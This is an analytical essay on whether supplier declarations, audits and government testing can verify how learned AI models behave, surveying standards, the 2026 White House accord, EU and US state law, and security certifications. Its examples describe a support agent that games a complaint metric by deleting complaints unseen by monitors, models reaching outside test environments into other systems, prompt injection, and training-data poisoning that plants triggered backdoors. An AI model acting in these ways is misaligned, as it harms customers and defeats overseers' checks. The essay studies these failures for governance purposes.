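# Can industry self-certification of security verify the behaviour of learned AI systems?

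## Self-certification, government testing and learned models

In self-certification, a company declares that its product meets a stated standard, without a government laboratory or other outside examiner having to test it first. Merkel (2021), in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a set of slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the supplier's own declaration as by far the most common form of assessment for products on the world market. Developers of AI models work under much the same arrangement. AP, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reports that the US government has largely trusted the technology industry to police itself, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 consists of voluntary promises.

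Unlike a radio or a kettle, an AI model behaves in ways that nobody wrote down. This matters a great deal for self-certification, because when a company declares its model secure, it is unclear what this shows about how the model will behave.

A hypothetical online shop buys a customer-support agent. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software, and ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) adds that such systems pursue their goals without constant human intervention. This one reads customers' messages and can use the shop's database to look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds. The developer sells it with a short assurance that it is secure.

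### Who does the assessing

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) publish the vocabulary that most of the world uses for this kind of checking. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), standard number 17000, defines its umbrella term, conformity assessment, as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The type of assessment depends on who carries it out. If the developer tests its own agent, that is first-party assessment. If the shop tries the agent on last year's complaints before buying, that is second-party assessment, because the shop has a user's interest in the product. Third-party assessment is done by a body, such as an outside laboratory, that is independent of the developer and has no user's interest in the product.

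Whether an assessment is internal or external depends on who controls the assessor. A consultant who acts on the developer's behalf and under its control still performs first-party assessment, even if the consultant belongs to a separate firm. Payment is less clear-cut. According to Merkel's slides, an independent assessor has no stake in the sale but does have a financial interest in the assessment. An evaluator that the developer picks and pays can therefore count as a third party, as long as the developer does not control its work.

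ISO and IEC also distinguish examining a product from vouching for it. Somebody reviews the results of the examination, decides that the product meets the requirements, and issues a statement saying so. The statement is called a declaration if the supplier issues it and a certification if a third party does. By these definitions, "self-certification" is a contradiction, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004), the standard for suppliers' declarations (17050-1), tells readers not to use the word, in case they confuse a declaration with the work of a certification body. People in policy debates still use it to mean a supplier's declaration of conformity.

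A proper declaration must identify the issuer and the exact product, list all the standards or other requirements that the product meets, note any limits on validity, and be signed and dated by an authorised person. It must be based on the results of a suitable activity such as testing, inspection or audit. The issuer also needs a procedure for reviewing the declaration if the design changes significantly or if there is evidence that the product may no longer conform. A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment Supplier's declaration of conformity Part 2* (2004), covers the supporting documents. Even if the supplier cites an outside laboratory, ISO/IEC leave full responsibility with the supplier.

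Under these rules, a developer cannot simply declare an agent "secure", because the word names no requirement. But the rules set no minimum standard for the requirement. The developer could require the agent to pass the developer's own 200-question quiz, run the quiz, and sign the declaration in good faith, and the shop would learn only that the agent had passed that quiz. The developer's own test results are enough, and ISO and IEC only recommend that someone other than the signatory review them.

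There is still a decent case for declarations. Whoever sets the requirement can also specify the evidence suppliers must provide, such as tests from an accredited laboratory. NIST gives the example of the US Federal Communications Commission, which adopted a rule recognising suppliers' declarations for certain digital devices. Merkel adds that other interested parties can check and challenge a published declaration. This works well for a radio, which a sceptical competitor can buy and measure, but less well for the support agent, because outsiders can only send it messages and observe its responses unless the developer publishes the model's internals.

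In government testing, a public body runs the tests itself. This fits somewhat awkwardly into the three-party scheme. It could count as second-party testing, since ISO/IEC list regulators that enforce consumer-protection law among their examples of second parties, on the ground that they represent users. But the state has a distinct authority. It acts for people who will never buy the product, including those the product might injure, and the law can let it obtain the product, publish its findings and keep the product off the market. AP compares government testing with that of cars, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs into walls with dummies inside. The agency also shares the data with the public and prescribes national safety standards.

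Most public bodies that test AI models lack such powers. The US framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, also works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the British government's AI Security Institute might not get to test the two companies' new models. Consent matters less once a model is on the market. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) recounts how the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested four chatbots that anyone could use, so a government does not always need powers of compulsion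 to run a test. A public examiner has less reason than the developer to shade the results, but if both send the same messages to the same agent, they will learn the same things about it.

### Where a learned model's behaviour comes from

If the shop's programmers had written the support system by hand, its code would contain a rule to refuse any request for a record that does not belong to the customer asking. An inspector could find that rule and confirm that every request must pass through it, including requests nobody has thought of yet.

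The agent contains no such line. Its code is fairly short, and it turns a message into numbers and combines them, layer after layer, with billions of other numbers called weights. In symbols, the output is *f*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is the input, *f* is the code and *w* stands for all the weights together. An inspector can read *f*, but a well-behaved agent and one that gives out other people's addresses may have the same *f* and differ only in *w*.

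Training sets the weights. They start out as more or less random numbers. A training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word (or piece of a word), and scores the error with a formula called the loss, *L*. Calculus then yields, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error, and the program nudges every weight that way:

*w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

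Here ∇*L*, the gradient, lists how steeply the error rises as each weight increases. The minus sign means that each weight moves in the direction that reduces the error, and η is a small number that scales the step. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. In later rounds it makes similar adjustments so that the model becomes more likely to produce answers and actions that human raters or automatic scorers mark highly. Nobody writes a rule about customer records at any point. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that the company's researchers design the rules of training, but not the particular behaviours that result.

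Training also corrects the model only on the examples it contains. Many different settings of the weights would score about equally well on those examples but produce different behaviour elsewhere. For example, one agent might have learned to protect customers' records, while another might have learned to refuse requests that resemble the suspicious ones in its training data. The two would behave alike until a customer asked in a new way. A learned failure is dangerous behaviour of this sort that training leaves in the weights, with no fault in the surrounding software.

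At present, an inspector cannot read a model's weights in anything like the way they could read code. The obstacle, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, is that the model's neurons, its small computing units, become active in patterns that match no concept a person would recognise. The researchers trained special models in which most weights are zero, and in these they could trace simple behaviours to small circuits. This is real progress, but the paper also reports that keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, and OpenAI has said that training a neural network adjusts billions of connections.

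### Three claims inside the word "secure"

The developer's assurance to the shop could mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

It could be a claim about intrusion, namely that outsiders cannot break in or steal the weights. For the support agent, one such property would be that *no one without an authorised staff account can log in to, or copy files from, the servers that hold the database and the weights*. Whether this is true depends on passwords, access rights, encryption and the code on the servers. Security engineers have long experience with these, and can work on them without knowing anything about what the model learned.

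It could instead be a claim that outsiders cannot turn the model to harmful ends. The property might then be that *no message that a customer can send will make the agent reveal another customer's record*. An attacker can defeat this property without breaking into anything, by typing a devious message that gets the agent to fetch the record with its own legitimate access. The attacker can also plant instructions in material that the agent will read while working, such as a product review. Engineers call this indirect prompt injection.

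Claims about conduct involve no attacker. The claim is that the model does not itself act harmfully or stray outside its task. For the shop, it could be that *when an honest customer makes an ordinary request, the agent changes only the records that the request concerns*. Suppose the developer trained the agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and deleting a complaint reduces that number. An agent that learned to delete complaints would be doing what its training rewarded. The usual name for this is specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal in a way that its designers did not want.

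NIST makes nearly the same distinctions. In January 2026, CAISI asked for public comments on agent security in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). NIST set aside the flaws that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication, and focused on risks that come with the model: hostile data, insecure models, and models that harm security even without hostile input.

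NIST's example of an insecure model, one with poisoned training data, fits more than one category. An outsider adds examples to the training data so that the model learns to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, which is called a backdoor. As with misuse, an outsider is to blame and can exploit the fault later without breaking in anywhere. But the fault is in the model's weights, so every shop that installs the agent also installs the backdoor.

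The shop can enforce some limits outside the model. If the database returns only the logged-in customer's records, the agent can't obtain anyone else's, however a prompt is worded and whatever the model has learned. An inspector can again check the restriction by reading code, and a developer can certify it about as soundly as anything else in ordinary software. But to be useful, the agent still needs some powers, such as those over that customer's address and refund, and how it uses them depends on what it learned.

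### Verifying a property and testing some cases

Verifying a property means showing that it holds in every case it covers. Let *X* be the set of all messages a customer could send. The misuse property is that, for every *x* in *X*, the output *f*(*x*; *w*) does not contain anyone else's record. Testing checks the outputs for only some messages in *X*. A single bad output refutes the property, but good outputs don't show that it holds for the untested messages.

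The rest of *X* is large. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, possible fifty-word messages, so a developer that tries a million of them has tried one in 10¹⁹⁴. Most of the untried messages are gibberish, but a property that begins "no message" covers gibberish too.

Ordinary programs also have more possible inputs than anyone can try, and their makers mostly test them rather than prove things about them. But a tester who can read the code has reason to generalize beyond the cases he tried, because he can see that the same line handles the others. A tester of a learned model mostly lacks that reason. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says it is hard to get results that generalize much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who works on AI evaluation at Stanford,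 told NPR that the difficulty grows as evaluators move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents together, because each step adds new sources of variation. By that reasoning, testing the support agent's model without the database and the refund tool is a poor guide to how the agent will behave in use.

Even on a single input, a few tests can miss a failure. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a reply to CAISI from researchers at Princeton, reports that an agent's results often vary from one run to the next, even when neither the task nor the conditions change. The researchers argue that this inconsistency alone can make an agent a security threat, even without a misaligned goal. Suppose the support agent reveals a record in one out of twenty runs on a given message, and the runs are independent. A tester who tries the message once will see nothing wrong 95% of the time, and one who tries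 it ten times will still see nothing wrong about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Testing is still useful. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that researches AI, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen thinks evaluations have already provided fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal beyond it.

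ISO and IEC use "verification" to mean something more modest than proof over every case, and their usage is a good guide to what a developer can honestly sign. Verifying a claim about past events or existing results means confirming that it is true. Claims about future use are validated instead, which means confirming only that they are plausible. Anyone with the logs can verify the claim that "the agent revealed no other customer's record in 5,000 test conversations". But the shop that is about to connect the agent to its database wants to know what the agent will do in future conversations, and a claim about that can only be validated.

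## Who certifies frontier AI now

Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) mostly vouch for their own models. Companies can buy commercial certificates such as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 from private auditors, and governments and developers have added many promises, plans and laws in the past few years. Many of these use similar words but differ a lot in force. For each one, it helps to ask what the developer claims, who checks the claim, what evidence the checker sees, and what happens if the claim turns out to be false.

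### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump signed an order the same day to replace the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, meaning that they behave as their makers intend. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should also keep the models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the problems they reveal get fixed. An independent external auditor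 or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board of directors receives all the reports.

The part about hacking is a strong claim about conduct. To ensure that a model never enters a system it shouldn't, a company would have to rule this out for every task the model might receive. Three signatories had already disclosed counterexamples. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

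The external auditor has the narrower job of assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The auditor therefore examines the company's safeguards, and may or may not examine the model.

Suppose the developer of a shop's support agent has a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the agent opens a record belonging to someone other than the customer in the conversation. The auditor confirms that the monitor runs around the clock, that alarms reach a member of staff, and that staff dealt with every alarm last year. Meanwhile, the agent has learned to delete complaints made by the customers it is talking to. This raises no alarm, because the monitor was built only to detect access to other customers' records. The auditor can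 still truthfully report that the controls are operating as intended.

A stricter auditor could read the same words more broadly. A control that is supposed to monitor alignment arguably isn't working if it misses deleted complaints, and the auditor would have to run the agent and then check the database to find out. The accord permits this but does not specify a single testing method or establish a common government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore say it had complied whether it gave its evaluator weeks with the model and the logs or just a folder of procedures.

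There is also little to deter a false claim. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes a promise to publish the findings. Some important companies are also outside the accord. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

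Still, each company has promised some form of outside review. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the audits and reviews should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. That seems doubtful unless the auditors test models rather than only inspect procedures. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

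### The deadlines of 3 December

The signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December to set deadlines for carrying out the accord. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls and "will aim" to have their independent board committees meet to review compliance.

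By the end of December, the companies must deliver a roadmap and timetable for putting the technical controls in place, according to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report on the meeting. None of these milestones sets a date for completing the controls.

The order is a bit odd, because the companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and an auditor needs a standard to audit against. The board committees have a similar problem, since they are supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards are due. This may not matter much in practice, as an auditor could spend January learning how the company works. But a favourable first review by a board committee would be weak evidence about any model, since it might show little more than that the company had appointed the right people and written its standards on time.

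The White House's account of the meeting also describes the auditor's task differently from the accord. In the wording CNA quotes, the auditor will now "monitor model safety", which sounds broader than checking whether controls operate as intended. If the companies take this literally, auditors will need access to the models and a way to test them. TNOnline reports that the companies stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing internal safeguards, and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. Much of what the accord will show about a model's behaviour therefore depends on standards that were unfinished when the companies agreed to hire the auditors.

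### A standards authority that the companies would run

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a permanent body to write such standards. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026) traces the public discussion of the idea to 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. He wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms, instead of creating a new federal agency. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026), OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with others on a standards body.

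Further details are less certain because they come from anonymous sources who spoke to the technology news site The Information. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies hope to launch the authority, tentatively under that name, at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would support outside organisations that test models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. It would also set qualifications for the auditors who evaluate models and laboratories.

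This could fix a weakness in self-certification, which is that a developer can write the test it then passes. If several developers had to use the same test, with the same tool access and number of attempts, a buyer could at least compare their results. An industry body would also presumably find it easier than a government to hire people who know how frontier models work.

The comparison with FINRA is misleading in one way, though, because a broker cannot resign from FINRA to avoid an examination without also giving up its business as a broker. FINRA is private and industry-funded, but American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it. FINRA can fine a member or bar it from the business, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and reviews its disciplinary decisions.

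The AI companies plan to start without government oversight, and Stan reports that they have not set out the authority's enforcement powers. Without a law behind it, the authority could presumably expel a member or withhold approval, but could not stop the member from selling its model. Either step might still hurt the member if customers or insurers insisted on approval, but the authority would have to be willing to embarrass one of its founders.

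Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to find a consensus within the industry before the government would intervene further.

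Who would have to take the tests is also undecided. According to 李, the working group does not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-source models in the first round of assessments, though it might include them later if their models became capable enough. The authority itself would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, and some people in the industry worry that this would let the founders raise a barrier against competitors, especially open-source developers. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

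The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator worked. For finding learned failures, the most important choice may be whether the authority tests models itself, and the working group has not agreed on this. If the authority only qualifies auditors, it will know only what they choose to report about a model's behaviour. If it runs its own tests, it can compare models directly and notice when a company's result looks too good.

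### Promises to other governments

In November 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and several governments signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a French-led declaration. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing of their models, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed.

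According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the signatories intend to build a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format so that readers can compare models. This may be their most useful promise for outsiders, because independent researchers could see which tests a developer ran and try the same ones on the released model. However, the assessments would contain only non-sensitive information, and a developer could reasonably count details of a serious failure as sensitive because they might help attackers.

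The declaration is non-binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

On 4 December, King Charles III hosted representatives of several AI companies at Buckingham Palace for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI. One of the ten principles is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. This is much too vague to certify under the ISO and IEC standard for a supplier's declaration, because no test result could settle whether a model was honest by design. The principles' backers did not design them to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*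 (2026). But the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use his country's G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify in November 2027.

### What European law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act gives legal force to a form of self-certification. It sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The shop's support agent would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk category. If the shop also bought an agent to rank job applicants, the provider would have to complete a conformity assessment before selling it, because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

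For recruitment, Article 43 requires the internal-control procedure in Annex VI, which involves no outside body. The provider checks that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the agent meets the requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, accuracy and robustness. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the agent after sale match the documentation. If all three checks pass, it signs a declaration of conformity. ISO and IEC would call this first-party assessment.

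The provider must test the agent, and Article 9 requires it to set the metrics and thresholds beforehand, so it cannot wait for the results and then pick the measure that makes the agent look best. But the provider still chooses much of what to measure, so it could check whether the agent ranks men and women alike on 10,000 past applications and never learn that the agent marks down anyone whose CV mentions a particular illness.

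For some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, Annex VII sets out a different procedure that involves a notified body, an independent assessor designated by an EU member state. A provider can choose between the two procedures if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If it hasn't, or if no such standards exist, it must use the Annex VII procedure.

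Besides reading documents, a notified body can demand further evidence or tests, and it can run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. Only after other reasonable means of checking have failed can it obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters (weights). This is called white-box access, whereas someone with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. It is unclear how much the notified body could learn from the weights, since nobody can yet read them as an inspector reads code.

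Under either procedure, if a declaration is false, national authorities can order the provider to correct the system or take it off the market. The Act also allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's main duties. These rules do not bind anyone yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside certain products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

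The EU AI Act has separate rules for frontier models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found, but does not need a certificate from a notified body.

A code of practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, adds detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models in addition to their own staff, unless a model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The first exception is sensible but a little circular, because the developer has to judge that the new model is as safe as the old one before the outsiders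 see it. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but a developer that does not sign must still show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### What American states require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. As enacted, it applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments and state how far they involved outside evaluators, though the law does not require them to involve any.

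The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An agent that deletes complaints falls far below this threshold. But developers must report to the state some incidents that involve no intruder, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The law therefore covers learned failures, but only grave ones, and it relies on the developer to notice them.

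SB 53 is unusually direct in penalizing false claims. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its own framework. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law could also help enforce other arrangements. If a company wrote an accord-style external audit into its California framework and then falsely stated that the audit had taken place, it would risk a penalty that the accord itself does not impose.

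But the prohibition does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer tests its model carefully, finds nothing, and announces that the model poses little risk. If the model contains a backdoor that the tests did not trigger, the announcement was wrong but quite possibly lawful. This exception is reasonable, since no one could sign anything if every honest mistake were an offence. But it also means that the penalty mostly deters lying and carelessness, and gives a developer little reason to look for a failure that a reasonable person would not have looked for.

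New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Two further California bills from 2025 dealt with AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over harm those models caused. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but if a certifier missed a failure in a model's learned behaviour, the victims could have found it harder to win compensation. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

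### Testing by the US government

When CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, examines a frontier model, it makes its own findings, based partly on the model's behaviour. In these respects, a government test has an advantage over an audit of company procedures. However, CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers don't give it the power to keep a model off the market if the result is bad.

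According to Asianet Newsable, some members of the working group on the standards authority believe CAISI lacks the means to test frontier models thoroughly, and want the authority to run additional evaluations. These members are working on a rival source of tests, so they have a stake in the question, but the companies they deal with see how CAISI works. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not specify how it would operate, according to Hindustan Times.

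| Arrangement | What the developer or examiner claims | Who checks | Evidence | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (2026) | Controls work, and models do not access systems in unintended ways | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | Each company and its auditor decide; minimum internal standards due 31 January 2027 | No legal sanction |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | The model or company meets industry standards | Qualified outside auditors, and possibly the authority | Tests before release; details undecided | Founders have not set out any powers |
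| Paris call (2026) | Developers disclose risks and allow some independent testing | Outside testers, to an unspecified extent | Test results and a public repository of assessments | Non-binding |
| EU AI Act, Annex VI | The high-risk system meets the Act's requirements | The provider | Its own tests and technical documentation | Fines; authorities can order withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | The same, for some biometric systems | A notified body | Documentation, further tests and, as a last resort, the weights | Fines; authorities can order withdrawal |
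| EU code of practice (2025) | The developer has assessed and reduced systemic risks | The developer and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | Evaluations of the model | The Commission can fine breaches of the Act |
| California's SB 53 | The developer follows its published framework for catastrophic risks | The developer; outside evaluation is optional | Published summaries and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation, with an exception for good faith |
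| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer follows its published safety framework | Mainly the developer | Published framework and incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| CAISI testing | The examiner's findings about a model | CAISI | Tests that the developer agrees to | No power to block release under a voluntary agreement |

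## What security tests examine and which failures they miss

Most of these arrangements let a company and its auditor decide what counts as evidence. The company will probably start with the security reports it already has, and may add one of the AI certificates that standards bodies and insurers now offer.

Suppose the developer of the shop's support agent has collected all of these, and the agent has learned to reduce the number of open complaints by deleting some. The shop lets it delete duplicate complaints, and it treats nearly all customers properly. But when a customer writes for the third time about the same order, the agent replies that the matter is settled and deletes the complaint. Nobody at the developer or the shop knows it does this.

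### Tests of the code and the company

A code scanner compares a program's source code with patterns that often cause trouble, checks the outside libraries it uses against databases of known vulnerabilities, and lists suspect lines. In the support agent's software, it might find that a programmer pasted customers' text straight into a database command, a serious flaw that could let an attacker insert his own command. But the agent's habit of deleting complaints comes from the weights, which are a large file of numbers rather than source code the scanner can compare with its patterns. Some scanners do check model files, because certain formats can carry code that runs when someone loads the model. These scanners can find such code, but they can't determine how the weights will make the agent behave.

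In a penetration test, the developer hires people to attack its systems. The testers agree on what they may attack and for how long, try to get in, and report the routes that worked. They might guess an administrator's password or find a forgotten server with a copy of the customer database. If the contract covers it, they can also send the agent malicious messages, so a penetration test can reveal prompt injection. But penetration testers look for things that an intruder could exploit, so they may miss that the agent deletes complaints from honest customers who write three times.

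SOC 2 is an examination by an accounting firm, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and its controls, which are the measures it takes to meet the institute's criteria. In a Type 1 examination, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. For example, if the company requires departing employees' accounts to be closed within a day, the auditor might check when the accounts of some former employees were closed. The company gets a report with the auditor's opinion, the tests and any exceptions found in testing.

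SOC 2 requires the security criteria and lets a company add others. One optional set, processing integrity, comes fairly close to covering the agent's conduct because it concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Suppose the developer opts in, and one of its controls is to check each month whether the complaints customers sent match those in the database. The auditor would confirm that the check took place, and the check could well expose the deletions, but the developer would first have to think of that control.

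For ISO/IEC 27001, a certification body examines how a company manages information security. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks there, and explains which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses. The auditors read the documents, check that staff follow them, and issue a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. They can fault the company for ignoring a risk that a competent one would have noticed, but they have little reason to fault it for leaving the deletion of third complaints out of its risk assessment, because nobody has seen that happen.

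The shop should still want these reports, because a developer that is careless with passwords could lose the shop's customer data no matter how well the agent behaved.

### Protecting the weights

RAND, an American research organisation, produced a more specialised scheme for frontier models in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). After interviewing 32 experts, it defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a system can likely stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 most professionals who attack opportunistically. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 4 most standard operations by leading state hackers. Level 5 could withstand even the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions.

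Each level has a list of minimum measures. At level 2, the developer keeps the weights only on servers, pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and submits to external reviews. At level 3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code attacks it. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave where the weights are stored. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them, which gives the developer some time to notice.

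RAND offered these lists as guidance, not as a complete standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since turned level 5 into requirements for AI data centres, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) has extended the approach to the know-how behind a model, which an employee could give away in a short conversation.

All of this work is about keeping secrets. RAND's weight-security levels cover the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and RAND explicitly excluded the model's integrity and the misuse of its normal interface. A developer could therefore reach level 5 while the support agent still deletes complaints, because guards and encryption protect the agent's weights from theft without changing how it behaves.

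Checks against tampering have a similar limit. When approving a model, a developer can compute a checksum of its file, a short number that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. A matching checksum later shows that the shop is running the model the developer approved. But the checksum will also match if the approved model already had a learned failure.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, studied seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched some options for AI. It rates government-enforced standards high for the security they would achieve and industry-led certification medium-low, partly because a voluntary scheme may set weaker standards to attract members.

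The industry scheme would use regular vulnerability scans and periodic third-party audits, while the government scheme would use inspections and the government's own penetration tests. The government scheme would be much better at preventing a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights. But both schemes' tests examine a company's defences, so a government team could try for a month to break in, fail, and still not learn that the agent deletes complaints. The government scheme would also protect whistleblowers, which might help more, but only if an employee had noticed the deletions.

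### A poisoned model in sound software

An outsider can put a failure into a model without attacking any of these defences. Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. An outsider can therefore poison the training data by publishing malicious text, usually to create a backdoor, which activates when the model reads a particular phrase called the trigger.

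Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it, as researchers used to assume. That assumption was reassuring because even a small percentage of a frontier model's data is an enormous amount of text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch on data it had poisoned.

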